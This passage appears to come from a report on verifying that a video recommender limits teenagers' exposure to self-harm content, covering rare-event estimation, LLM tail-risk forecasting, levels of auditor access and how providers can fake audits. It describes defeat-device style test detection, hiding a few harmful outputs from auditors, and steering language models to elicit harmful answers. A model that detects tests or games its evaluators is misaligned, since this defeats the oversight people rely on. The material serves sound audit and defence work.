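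Relying too heavily on the risk scores makes estimates less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but using its fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. When they made the scores less accurate, the estimates stayed right on average, but the margin grew by up to 63%.

As with replays, a single heavily weighted case can distort the estimate. Suppose a coded clip looks so innocent that its chance of selection is a hundredth of normal. If it appears once in a sample of 300,000, it will count as 100 cases and raise the estimate to 1 in 3,000. The auditor can avoid this distortion by drawing half the checks at random, so that no case counts more than twice. But if the scores miss a kind of harm entirely, only the random half protects against it, and 150,000 clean checks can rule out only rates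 above 1 in 50,000.

### Accelerated tests of self-driving cars

Importance sampling is harder to apply when harm builds up over a sequence of events. The closest worked precedent is self-driving car testing. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) simulated a self-driving car on a highway among vehicles that nearly always behaved as real drivers had in recorded data. At critical moments, the program picked the vehicle that posed the greatest danger and sometimes made it do something risky, such as cut in sharply. To choose the manoeuvre, the program multiplied how often real drivers make it by how likely it was to cause a crash.

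Each simulated crash then received a weight:

$$w=\prod_k\frac{P(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)}$$

$P(u_k\mid s_k)$ is the chance that a real driver makes manoeuvre $u_k$ in situation $s_k$, and $q(u_k\mid s_k)$ is the chance that the simulated driver makes it in the test. If real drivers cut in once in 1,000 such situations and the simulated driver does so half the time, a crash that follows counts as 1/500 of a crash.

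The program altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the car. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 87,400 drives of 400 metres for one simulated car, instead of 43.9 million, and 23,200 for another, instead of 141 million. These are reductions of about 500-fold and 6,000-fold.

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when another vehicle should make a dangerous move (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). In one highway simulation, the car crashed in about 1 test in 310, compared with 1 in 6.3 million in ordinary simulated traffic. The team weighted the results to correct for the added dangerous moves, which would otherwise have overstated the crash rate by a factor of about 20,000. The weighted rates matched those in ordinary simulated traffic for each type of crash, within the precision of the test. The team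 also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and needed 156 and 117 runs for estimates that would have taken more than 20 million runs in ordinary traffic.

In one version of the training, crashes became more frequent as the network learned, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate came out too low. Feng and colleagues found the error by comparing that estimate with one from ordinary simulated traffic. An auditor could run a similar comparison on a more common outcome, such as a feed in which a third of the videos are sad.

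For a feed, the equivalent of a dangerous driver is a test account that mostly behaves like a real teenager but lingers on sad videos more often. If teenagers linger on a sad video 3% of the time and the test account does so 30% of the time, each time the account lingers, the weight of the result is divided by ten. A harmful feed that appears after the account has lingered five times counts as about 1/100,000 of a case, leaving aside a smaller correction for the sad videos it skipped. If the true figure for teenagers were 4%, the correct weight would be about four times as large after five lingers and more than 300 times as large after 20.

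Small errors in the model of behaviour matter less in traffic because a crash usually depends on a few vehicles over a few seconds. Feng and colleagues note that crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries in the United States in 2018. Their program can therefore leave most choices alone, which is essential because they show that the variance of an importance-sampling estimate can grow exponentially with the number of choices it alters. A harmful feed, by contrast, may develop over 1,400 videos and hundreds of small reactions.

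People are also harder to model than vehicles. The 2021 study assumed that a driver's next manoeuvre depends only on the current positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and that drivers choose independently. A teenager's next choice may depend on an argument at school, last night's videos or a clip that a friend has just sent. The driving data came from a database covering 34.9 million miles. A large platform also has plenty of viewing records, but they leave out offline events such as the argument, and they show how teenagers reacted to the old model's feed rather than the new one's. Accelerated testing of a feed is therefore plausible for short sessions, but for a whole week the weights would probably be too uncertain for an auditor to decide whether a model passes.

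### Searching for a path to harm

Weighting is unnecessary if the auditor only wants to know whether a harmful feed is possible. The auditor can then use an adaptive search, in which a program tries different behaviours and concentrates on those that bring the feed closer to harm.

In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) designed such a search for TikTok. The program learns by trial and error whether to like, watch, share or skip each video. Its reward depends on how closely the next video matches a chosen topic and mood. But learning this way takes thousands of videos, and each thousand would take at least eight hours. TikTok's bot detection also sometimes stopped the accounts from watching more. The researchers therefore tested a simpler rule of liking videos that a classifier judged to match the target and skipping the others.

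After about 125 videos, an account targeting sad videos about mental health had received twice as many of them as a comparison account that only scrolled. By the end of the experiment, it had received three times as many, although it had stopped liking anything. Some of these videos were about depression and self-harm. When the target was sadness on any topic, the feed hardly differed from the comparison feed. Le and colleagues suspect that TikTok personalises by topic more than by mood.

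Each experiment used only one account, so chance may explain part of these differences, and the classifier was poor at recognising self-harm videos. The result is still reasonable evidence that likes alone can steer a feed towards distressing videos, but it doesn't show how many teenagers use the app this way. An auditor could look for the same behaviour in the platform's records. If 1 account in 20,000 behaved like the test account and received a similar feed, about 500 of the 10 million teenagers would be affected. Other behaviours could lead to the same harm, so the true number might be higher.

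A search that finds no harm is weaker evidence than one that does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that an optimiser can miss a harmful behaviour if it searches in the wrong place or stops too early, and can also find cases too rare to occur in practice. Even a successful search may miss other failures. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes that searches for failures in autonomous systems tend to settle on a single one, such as the most extreme. An auditor can counter this by starting from accounts with different ages, languages and interests, and by giving the search program no reward for paths it has already found.

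A search can also yield a rate if it moves towards harm in steps of known probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that splits a rare probability into a product of conditional ones. For a feed, the calculation might be:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{20}}_{\text{feed turns sad}}\times\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{20}}_{\text{sad feed turns to self-harm}}\times\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{25}}_{\text{five harmful videos follow}}=\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}$$

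On a private copy of the app, the auditor would run 1,000 randomly drawn accounts and save the roughly 50 whose feeds turn sad. The auditor would then restart copies of those 50 to make 1,000 new runs, and repeat the process at the next step. About 3,000 runs would produce 40 heavily exposed accounts, while the auditor would need about 400,000 accounts to find as many by random sampling. The 40 would be weaker evidence than 40 independent cases, because many would share the same early history. The test accounts would have to behave realistically at every step.

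Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) object in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that these methods deliberately produce many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. This is less serious for a feed, because test accounts can receive harmful videos without a child seeing them, though reviewers still have to watch some.

### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They studied language models, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may have a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering it on the next attempt. Each request therefore has its own failure probability $p$, which testers can measure even if they never see a failure.

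The method converts each probability into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the very small values. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line to the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of requests that score above $\psi$:

$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

To forecast the worst of $n$ requests, testers set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

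For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a failure probability of 0.06%, which is a score of about −2, and the worst in 1,000 has a failure probability of 1.1%, which is a score of about −1.5. The line then rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in requests, so it reaches −0.5 at 100,000 requests. That score corresponds to a forecast failure probability of about 19% for the worst of the 100,000. Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that describes the extremes of many kinds of data.

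The forecasting method was tested mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

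These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but they are too imprecise for an auditor to decide whether a model meets a limit. The worst-case forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues were more accurate in forecasting how many requests would exceed a given failure probability, a quantity closer to the repeat-exposure limit, but the typical error was still a factor of six or seven.

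To apply this method to a recommender, the auditor would first need a failure probability for each test account. If the recommender always returns the same list for the same request, that probability is either 0 or 1, so the auditor has no trend to extrapolate. The auditor could instead rerun each account's week many times, randomly varying what the account watches or what is recommended, and record how often the account receives five or more self-harm videos.

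One run per account wouldn't be enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. It complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. They also used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer attempts, by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common and then reweighting the results. An outside auditor would need access to a ranking model's internals to do the same.

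Alternatively, the auditor could score each account by the share of harmful videos in its feed. This takes fewer resources but is too coarse for a rare harm. Suppose 900 accounts each watch 1,400 videos, 1 in 100,000 videos is harmful, and the harm is evenly spread. About 12 accounts would see a harmful video, and nearly all of them would see exactly one. The ten highest scores would be almost identical, so the auditor couldn't fit a meaningful line to them.

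The test accounts must also be a random sample of the kinds of users the model will serve. If the auditor designs them to be risky, nobody knows whether the worst one is a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-ten-million case, so the forecast has no known frequency to start from. But a random sample of 900 accounts, like the trial of 1,500, would probably miss harm that falls on only 1,000 of the 10 million teenagers. The line would then reflect how ordinary feeds vary, which may have little to do with the feeds of those 1,000.

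Later tests suggest that this weakness is serious. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real prompts labelled "toxic" and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. They also show mathematically that the forecast can be far too low when the test lacks a rare kind of input that users will later supply.

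Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on a program that has to avoid traps as it moves through a grid. They believe this was its first use outside language models. Using it on a feed would therefore be untested. It would mean going from single answers to weeks of viewing, during which the recommender and the user influence each other. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the inputs change after the test, as they do daily on a video platform.

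An auditor could still use the forecast as a warning. If results from 10,000 random accounts implied that the worst-affected teenager among 10 million would almost certainly receive five self-harm videos in a week, the auditor would have good reason to search for such a feed before launch. But a reassuring forecast shouldn't count towards a pass, and the auditor would still have to follow about 30,000 accounts to test the repeat-exposure limit.

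## What auditors can verify at each level of access

Suppose the short-video platform tells its auditor that the new ranking model meets both limits, that its safety filter catches 95% of self-harm videos, and that the ranking score gives no weight to predicted viewing time. A few test accounts might reveal a recommendation that the model shouldn't make. The auditor needs a record of what the model recommends to everyone to check the overall limit, and needs the code and its settings to check the score.

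Researchers describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they define grey-box differently. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define it as a limited view of a model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to logs and configuration but not to the model's internals. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditor could access.

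### The live app and a private copy

With only the public app, an auditor can test the current ranking model but not the new one. If the platform says that its feed never shows self-harm videos to 13-year-olds, the auditor can disprove this by recording one example, but can't prove it, however many test accounts are shown no such videos. The auditor also can't settle a claim about the harm rate among all teenagers, because test accounts aren't a random sample of them.

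A private copy lets the auditor query the new model before release. Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that a meaningful audit needs at least the ability to choose inputs and observe outputs. The same training data, training method or architecture can produce many different models, so an auditor can't tell from these alone how the released model will behave. A black-box test also keeps working when developers change the architecture, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form, so it suits a platform that updates its model every week.

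An auditor with black-box access sees only the finished feed. If it contains no self-harm videos, the filter may have removed 50 of them, or the ranking model may have placed them all near the bottom. A new code word that got past the filter would be much more dangerous in the first case, where the filter was keeping the videos out. Casper and colleagues likewise object that black-box tests in general don't let auditors study a filter separately from the rest of the system.

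### Exposure logs

Exposure logs record which account received which video, and when. For an unreleased model, the platform can produce them with a silent run. An auditor can confirm that the model meets the overall limit for the period covered by drawing a random sample from complete logs and having reviewers label it. The auditor can't confirm from these logs that the model meets the repeat-exposure limit, because a silent run leaves out the new model's effect on what teenagers watch next.

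The auditor has to check the labels as well as the arithmetic. In August 2020, Meta promised an independent assessment (Sarang, *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*). In May 2022, EY found that Meta's controls were suitable and that the prevalence figures it had published for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated. EY had examined how Meta collected the data, moved it through its systems and combined it, according to Meta's scope note (2022).

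EY's opinion, printed in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), expressly excludes how Meta identified and labelled violating content. At least two of Meta's reviewers judged each sampled view, and a third settled disagreements. If the reviewers had all missed the same coded self-harm clips, the published figure could have been wrong even if Meta had calculated it correctly.

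EY could have closed this gap by reviewing a small random sample of views. Meta reported that violating suicide and self-injury content made up "at most 0.05%" of views on Facebook, and the same on Instagram. By the rule of three, finding no violations in 6,000 randomly chosen views would have confirmed the figure for one of the apps, and reviewing them would have taken about 50 hours. Checking the overall limit in the running example this way would take 50 times as long.

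Meta's sample also left out some languages and some parts of its apps, though the parts it covered accounted for more than 90% of views. If a tenth of the short-video platform's impressions similarly went unmeasured and had a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, those impressions alone would be enough to reach the overall limit of 1 in 100,000.

Logs contain teenagers' viewing histories, so a platform has good reason not to hand out copies. The Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist content online, tested an alternative in which outside researchers sent queries to the platform, and software called PySyft ran them on the data and returned only the results. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* explains that the project also used differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person.

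LinkedIn made about 70 million rows of impression data available for remote access, according to OpenDP, which supplied the privacy software. *OpenMined*, a page on the British government's website, reports that the first phase ended in November 2023, after deployments at LinkedIn and Dailymotion and access for four outside researchers. This is good evidence that remote access can work on real recommender data, but the trial was small. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) still described a global research network as something participants hoped to build.

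Noise added for privacy is a problem when counts are very small. At one common setting (a privacy parameter of 1), it changes a count of accounts by at most three about 95% of the time. That hardly affects a count of 1,000 heavily exposed teenagers among 10 million. But an auditor who follows 30,000 accounts needs to find no heavily exposed ones, and the noise could make a count of two appear as zero. For that test, the platform should give exact counts to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

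Article 40 of the EU's DSA gives vetted researchers access to non-public data that they need to assess systemic risks. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the article neither mentions source code nor excludes it. Regulators can already require very large platforms to explain the design and logic of their recommenders. Researcher access is better suited to live feeds than to unreleased models, because researchers must first apply and pass vetting and would probably receive the data after launch.

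### Code and settings

Code audits of recommenders are very rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, of which only one, a study of news apps, inspected source code directly. They themselves audited the code that X published in 2025, which has roughly 615,000 lines across dozens of services.

Nobody could realistically read all of that from start to finish, so they worked backwards. They listed the components that X described as live or recently changed, then began at the code that assembles the timeline a user sees. From there they traced each decision back to the data, model or setting behind it, and set aside any code that the timeline no longer used. Where the trail left the published code, they recorded a dead end. They sorted components into four classes by how much an outsider could inspect, and found 13 dead ends:

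| Class | What the auditor can see | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | None |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values used in the live system | Settings for the account reputation score; the 30 ranking weights; the switches that turn major components on |
| III. Interface only | A request to an outside service or model, and the kind of answer it returns | The default ranking model; an alternative ranking model; interest-similarity scores; the system that produces Grok's labels; Grok's topic codes; an index of "evergreen" videos |
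| IV. Opaque | Only a name | Definitions of Grok's labels; the list of "evergreen" posts; the source of three kinds of verification badge; the product behind the video carousel |

A single post passes through several classes. Bekavac and Mayer traced a paying user's reply to the feed of someone who didn't follow that user. The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours is in Class I, the weights that combine the ranking model's predictions are in Class II, and the ranking model itself is in Class III. The code for the four Grok filters is visible, but it acts on labels from a Class III system.

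Filtering and ranking are the hardest stages to inspect because the decisive calculations happen outside the published code. All 30 ranking weights in X's code are set to zero, which would give every post a score of zero, so the values X uses must come from outside the release. An auditor who had similar code from the short-video platform would know that the system predicts viewing time, but not whether it gives more weight to viewing time than to a complaint.

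The filters have become harder to inspect too. In 2023, X published the design of the classifiers it used for safety decisions, though not their weights. The 2025 code can instead use labels from Grok, and X doesn't define "spam" or "low quality" in the release. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer cite a "safety blocklist" in Meta's AI agent Muse that included the websites of the BBC and the *New York Times*. Even with Grok's instructions and weights, an auditor might not be able to reproduce the original labels, because the model may label the same post differently the next time. X stores each post's labels, so an auditor should ask for those.

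Checking which code still runs prevented some false findings. The release contains references to 36 settings that look like dead ends but belong to 2023 code that the current timeline doesn't use. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of paying users' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else, but the 2025 timeline no longer applies those boosts. The ranking model still receives the author's verification status, but auditors can't tell from the code how much difference it makes.

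Bekavac and Mayer can't tell which settings were active on the live service, and outsiders can't confirm that the published code is the code that runs. Their audit doesn't cover the newer code that X published in January 2026. They ask platforms to release the settings in use, mark which code is live, and keep published versions up to date with the live system.

With that information, the auditor in the running example could confirm that the score gives no weight to predicted viewing time. They could also run the filter by itself on known self-harm videos. But they couldn't confirm a harm rate from the code alone, because the rate also depends on the trained model, the videos and the teenagers.

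### Switching off parts of the pipeline

An auditor who can change settings on the private copy can switch off a component and see how the feed changes. Suppose a coded clip reaches a teenager, and the auditor suspects one of the retrieval routes, the methods that run side by side to collect candidates. The auditor can switch that route off and check whether the clip still appears. If it does, the route does not seem to be the cause.

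Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *FunnelAudit* that switching off one component at a time misses most of the components responsible for a result. They built a recommender with nine retrieval routes and a ranking model, and ran it on public records of film ratings, beauty products and online shopping. In one case, they asked why *Mary Poppins* was missing from a user's top ten. One route had not retrieved the film, and switching off that route alone made no difference. Switching off three other routes also left the film out, but when all four were off, it rose to sixth place. The first route had been supporting other films, which had crowded out *Mary Poppins*.

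They call a component responsible if switching it off changes the outcome, possibly after switching off others that don't change the outcome by themselves. If the smallest such set of others has $\kappa$ members, the degree of responsibility is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+\kappa}$$

A component that changes the outcome by itself scores 1, and the route in the *Mary Poppins* case scores 1/4. Across 258,809 cases in which an item was shown or left out, switching off one component at a time found only 0.36% to 7.45% of the responsible components, depending on the data and on how the system combined its routes. Trying up to 128 random combinations for each component found about 71% to 94% of them.

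An auditor can try all 512 on-off combinations of nine routes. X's retrieval merges about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, which gives more than 34 billion combinations. An auditor would have to sample these, and finding nothing in the sample wouldn't rule out a route. The platform must also rerun every later stage after each change, since a new set of candidates can alter the ranking.

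Removing a route to block one harmful clip may let in another, so the auditor should retest the whole feed after a repair. Li and colleagues worked with reconstructed pipelines and didn't switch off the ranking model or any safety filter, so their percentages may not apply to a commercial feed.

### Weights and training data

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a system is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to try them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A company that knows the tests can correct the answers to those tests without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box tests also do little to reveal the cause of a failure.

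With the weights, an auditor can calculate how a small change in each input would alter the output, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. In the running example, they could look for the viewing history that moves a coded clip furthest up the feed. They could also check whether the model represents distress internally, and whether that representation raises the scores of self-harm videos. Casper and colleagues think that thoroughly understanding a model's internals could provide evidence that a failure is absent, but acknowledge that this is an unsolved research problem for large models.

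Their case is stronger for worst-case failures than for rates, because a random sample from a silent run is enough to estimate the overall harm rate. Much of their evidence also comes from language and image models, which take different inputs from ranking models.

Auditors can use training data to confirm narrower claims, such as whether the platform trained its model on any video in a list of known self-harm clips, but not to confirm how the model behaves. They might find that the data included few distressed teenagers, which would be a good reason to test more accounts like theirs.

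While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google was right that outputs are better evidence than code for measuring a harm rate, but that doesn't justify withholding the code from an auditor who needs to explain the rate. Cen and Alur largely agree with Casper and colleagues. They treat black-box access as the minimum and add that auditors cannot learn the developers' reasoning or intentions from outputs, though these often matter in law.

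Later work warns against treating access as the goal. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) distinguishes access from usable evidence, and tests whether reports written by language models rely on internal evidence from the wrong case. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outsiders often see real-world behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests, so even a company's own staff lack a complete view. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside auditors of the most advanced AI models still often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

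### Staff and internal experiments

Auditors need access to staff and experiment records to learn why the company chose its ranking model, which alternatives it tested and what worried staff about the results. They should check what staff tell them against the records, because people may forget details or misreport them to protect their jobs. The records can also show that the company tested a safer version and rejected it, which auditors could not discover by testing the chosen model.

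Companies' own methods are also the best available for studying how recommenders affect users, according to *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a report on terrorist and violent extremist content. It proposed that companies use those methods to answer questions in the public interest. For the new ranking model, only a staged rollout among these experiments could confirm the repeat-exposure limit with real teenagers, and it raises the consent and safety problems already described.

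Deep access doesn't make a reviewer independent. Oracle was once responsible for auditing how TikTok handled US users' data, according to ITPro's *Oracle to act as US data auditor for TikTok*. In December 2025, TikTok signed agreements with Oracle and two other investors to create a joint venture for its US business, according to *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (Ortutay, 2025). The venture is responsible for retraining, testing and updating the recommendation algorithm on US data, and TikTok has said that Oracle's cloud will house it, according to PYMNTS. As an investor in the venture and host of the algorithm, Oracle would not be a third-party auditor.

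The venture's safeguards also have a different purpose from an audit for harmful videos. Its employees are to review the source code for signs of Chinese manipulation, according to a letter from US Senator Markey (2026). On 29 May 2026, he was still asking Oracle for the contract terms of its role in that review and the number of algorithms the venture would retrain under its oversight, according to his office. In a separate letter to the venture, Markey pointed out that a more thorough code review means slower updates. That conflict would be acute for a platform that changes its feed every week.

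### Claims against access

The table shows what an auditor can verify about the new ranking model at each level of access, except that the live app only provides evidence about the current model. Each level includes the access to its left, and the logs come from a silent run. "Confirm" means the auditor can support the claim for the version and period tested, with 95% confidence if the claim is about a rate. "Refute" means the auditor can disprove the claim but can't confirm it.

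| Claim | Live app | Private copy | Exposure logs | Code and settings | Weights and training data | Staff and internal experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feed never shows self-harm videos to 13-year-olds | Refute | Refute | Refute | Refute | Refute | Refute |
| At most 1 impression in 100,000 is harmful | No | Test accounts only | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm |
| At most 1 account in 10,000 receives five or more harmful videos in a week | No | Test accounts only | Refute | Refute | Refute | Confirm, with a staged rollout |
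| The filter catches 95% of a set of known self-harm videos | No | No | No | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm |
| The score gives no weight to predicted viewing time | No | No | No | Confirm | Confirm | Confirm |
| The training data contained none of a list of known self-harm videos | No | No | No | No | Confirm | Confirm |
| The company compared this model with safer alternatives | No | No | No | No | No | Confirm |

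### Why platforms refuse more

Platforms cite privacy, trade secrets and security as reasons to limit auditors' access. Privacy is a strong reason not to copy viewing logs, but it hardly applies to ranking weights or filter settings, where trade secrets matter more. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure the most valuable intellectual property that an auditor could ask for. They also quote the DSA's requirement that audits protect the confidentiality of what auditors learn, which addresses commercial secrecy without denying auditors access.

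The security argument is that people who know the moderation rules can evade them. Bekavac and Mayer accept this as one reason for the gaps in X's release. If the short-video platform published its list of code words for self-harm, uploaders would quickly invent new ones. This is a reason not to publish the list, but an auditor can still examine it in confidence.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. The platform can give the auditor a mock model for developing tests, then run those tests on its own servers so that the weights never leave. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, can add penalties for leaks. Employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly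 recruit researchers from competitors.

These safeguards are incomplete. Casper and colleagues say nobody has worked out how to make remote access both flexible and secure, and that some seemingly harmless results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. They want a process for settling disputes over particular requests, which seems better than letting the platform decide alone.

The amount of access could also depend on the release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access for a model with much greater abilities. For recommenders, access should depend on the possible harm, not the size of the update.

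### Rechecking part of the platform's work

Even with full access, an auditor may not be able to afford to label all the outputs it needs. The platform can instead label a large random sample and let the auditor recheck a random subset. The platform must submit all its labels before it learns which ones the auditor will recheck. Otherwise, it could label those accurately and falsify the rest.

Suppose the platform says that 20% of the videos in a feed are sad, when the true figure is 30%. To support its claim, it must mislabel about 10% of the sample. Each label the auditor rechecks then has a 1 in 10 chance of being false, so 29 rechecks will catch at least one false label about 95% of the time. An auditor working alone would have to judge about 200 videos to tell 20% from 30% with similar confidence.

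*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) covers the general case, in which the auditor should usually accept a claimed rate if the true rate is within $\varepsilon_c$ of it and usually reject it if the true rate is more than $\varepsilon_f$ away. The tolerated gap is $g=\varepsilon_f-\varepsilon_c$. The platform evaluates on the order of $1/g^2$ items, and the auditor evaluates on the order of $1/g$. For a gap of one percentage point, that is about 10,000 items for the platform and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constant factors.

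The platform needs $1/g^2$ items because the error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The auditor needs fewer because a platform that wants to shift the average by $g$ must falsify about that share of its labels. The chance that $3/g$ random rechecks miss them all is

$$(1-g)^{3/g}\approx e^{-3}\approx 5\%$$

This saving disappears when the claimed rate of harm is near zero, as Couteau and colleagues point out. If the platform claims that its model causes no harm and the auditor will tolerate a rate of at most $g$, the auditor can apply the rule of three and judge $3/g$ random items. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000 checks with either rechecking or direct sampling. Rechecking would also require the platform to make on the order of $1/g^2$, or 10 billion, checks.

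If the test allows some harmful cases, the auditor can still save work compared with judging the whole sample, though less. In the test of 1.94 million recommendations that permits 12 harmful ones, a model exactly at the limit would produce about 19, so the platform would have to hide seven to pass. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the seven, the auditor would need to recheck about 35% of the labels, or 675,000. That is more than twice the work of the smallest direct test.

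Rare harms are even harder to verify when the platform and the auditor disagree in good faith about labels. The method that Couteau and colleagues propose for this problem requires the average disagreement between their labels to be less than half the tolerated gap. If that gap is 1 in 100,000, they must disagree on fewer than 1 label in 200,000. Saffari and Pierri's pairs of reviewers disagreed on about one video in five, though they were judging a much wider range of harms.

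Several auditors can share one large evaluation if a program generates the test accounts. The platform first fixes the model, the program and the definition of harm, and a later lottery draw determines which accounts the program generates. The platform evaluates these accounts once, and each auditor rechecks a different random part of the set. The result applies only to the generated accounts. If the probability of an outcome can differ by up to one percentage point between generated accounts and those of real teenagers, the measured harm rate could be wrong by 1,000 times the overall limit.

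## Checking that a passed test means less harm

A ranking model that passes its tests should show teenagers fewer self-harm videos than one that fails. That may not happen if the platform gave the auditor a different system from the one the public uses, if it lowered the measured score without reducing the harm, or if the auditor had a reason to be lenient.

### A different system from the public's

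Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software turned the emissions controls on fully only during a test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

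The laboratory readings were accurate, but they did not reflect how the cars ran on the road. Regulators found the software after independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

A platform could recognise an auditor's test account in a similar way, for instance because the account is a week old and watches videos on a regular schedule. On a private copy of the app, every account belongs to the auditor, so the platform wouldn't need to look for such signs. An engineer could also leave a stricter safety filter on in the private copy by mistake, and the auditor would then pass a feed that no teenager receives.

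A company can sometimes fake an audit result by changing very few outputs. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) considers an audit that compares how often a model gives two groups of people a favourable answer. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, a company can hide a gap of one percentage point by altering two answers. A platform can hide rare harm just as easily. If its ranking model is at the overall limit of 1 harmful recommendation in 100,000, a test of 300,000 recommendations would contain about three harmful ones, and removing them would produce a clean result.

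Auditors can plant "canaries", queries whose true answers they already know. If the platform alters $m$ of $n$ answers, the chance that $k$ canaries expose it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

where $q$ is the chance that the platform fails to recognise a canary. Even if the platform recognises none of them, 1,000 canaries have only a 1% chance of exposing three altered answers among 300,000.

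Godinot and colleagues therefore propose keeping the test set secret from the platform. The platform answers a much larger set of queries and commits to its answers. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval then lets the auditor read some answers without revealing which ones. In the test of 1.94 million recommendations that permits 12 harmful ones, a platform that knew the test set could pass a model whose harm rate is at the limit by hiding seven harmful recommendations. If the auditor secretly drew the test set from 19.4 million recommendations, the platform would have to hide about 117 to have a 95% chance of passing. Hiding 117 takes more effort and leaves more evidence, but rechecking one recommendation at random would still have only about a 1 in 166,000 chance of finding a hidden case.

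### Unannounced accounts and donated data

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) that more queries can't solve the problem if they all go through an interface the platform controls. A platform that knows the queries and the measure can return any set of answers that passes. The auditor needs a second source the platform doesn't control, such as the screens ordinary users see.

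The auditor can check the private copy of an unreleased model against the live app only after launch. They can then open accounts on the live app without telling the platform, give those accounts the same viewing histories as accounts on the private copy, and compare the feeds. The platform may still recognise these accounts as automated, as TikTok's bot detection sometimes did in the *AutoLike* experiments.

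Real users are harder to single out, and some may agree to donate a record of what the app showed them. Suppose sad videos made up 4% of the feed for test accounts on the private copy, but 8% for 500 donors with similar histories. Together the donors would see 700,000 videos in a week, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but they might differ from the test accounts in ways the auditor hasn't noticed. The auditor could check this by running the audited version on the donors' recorded requests.

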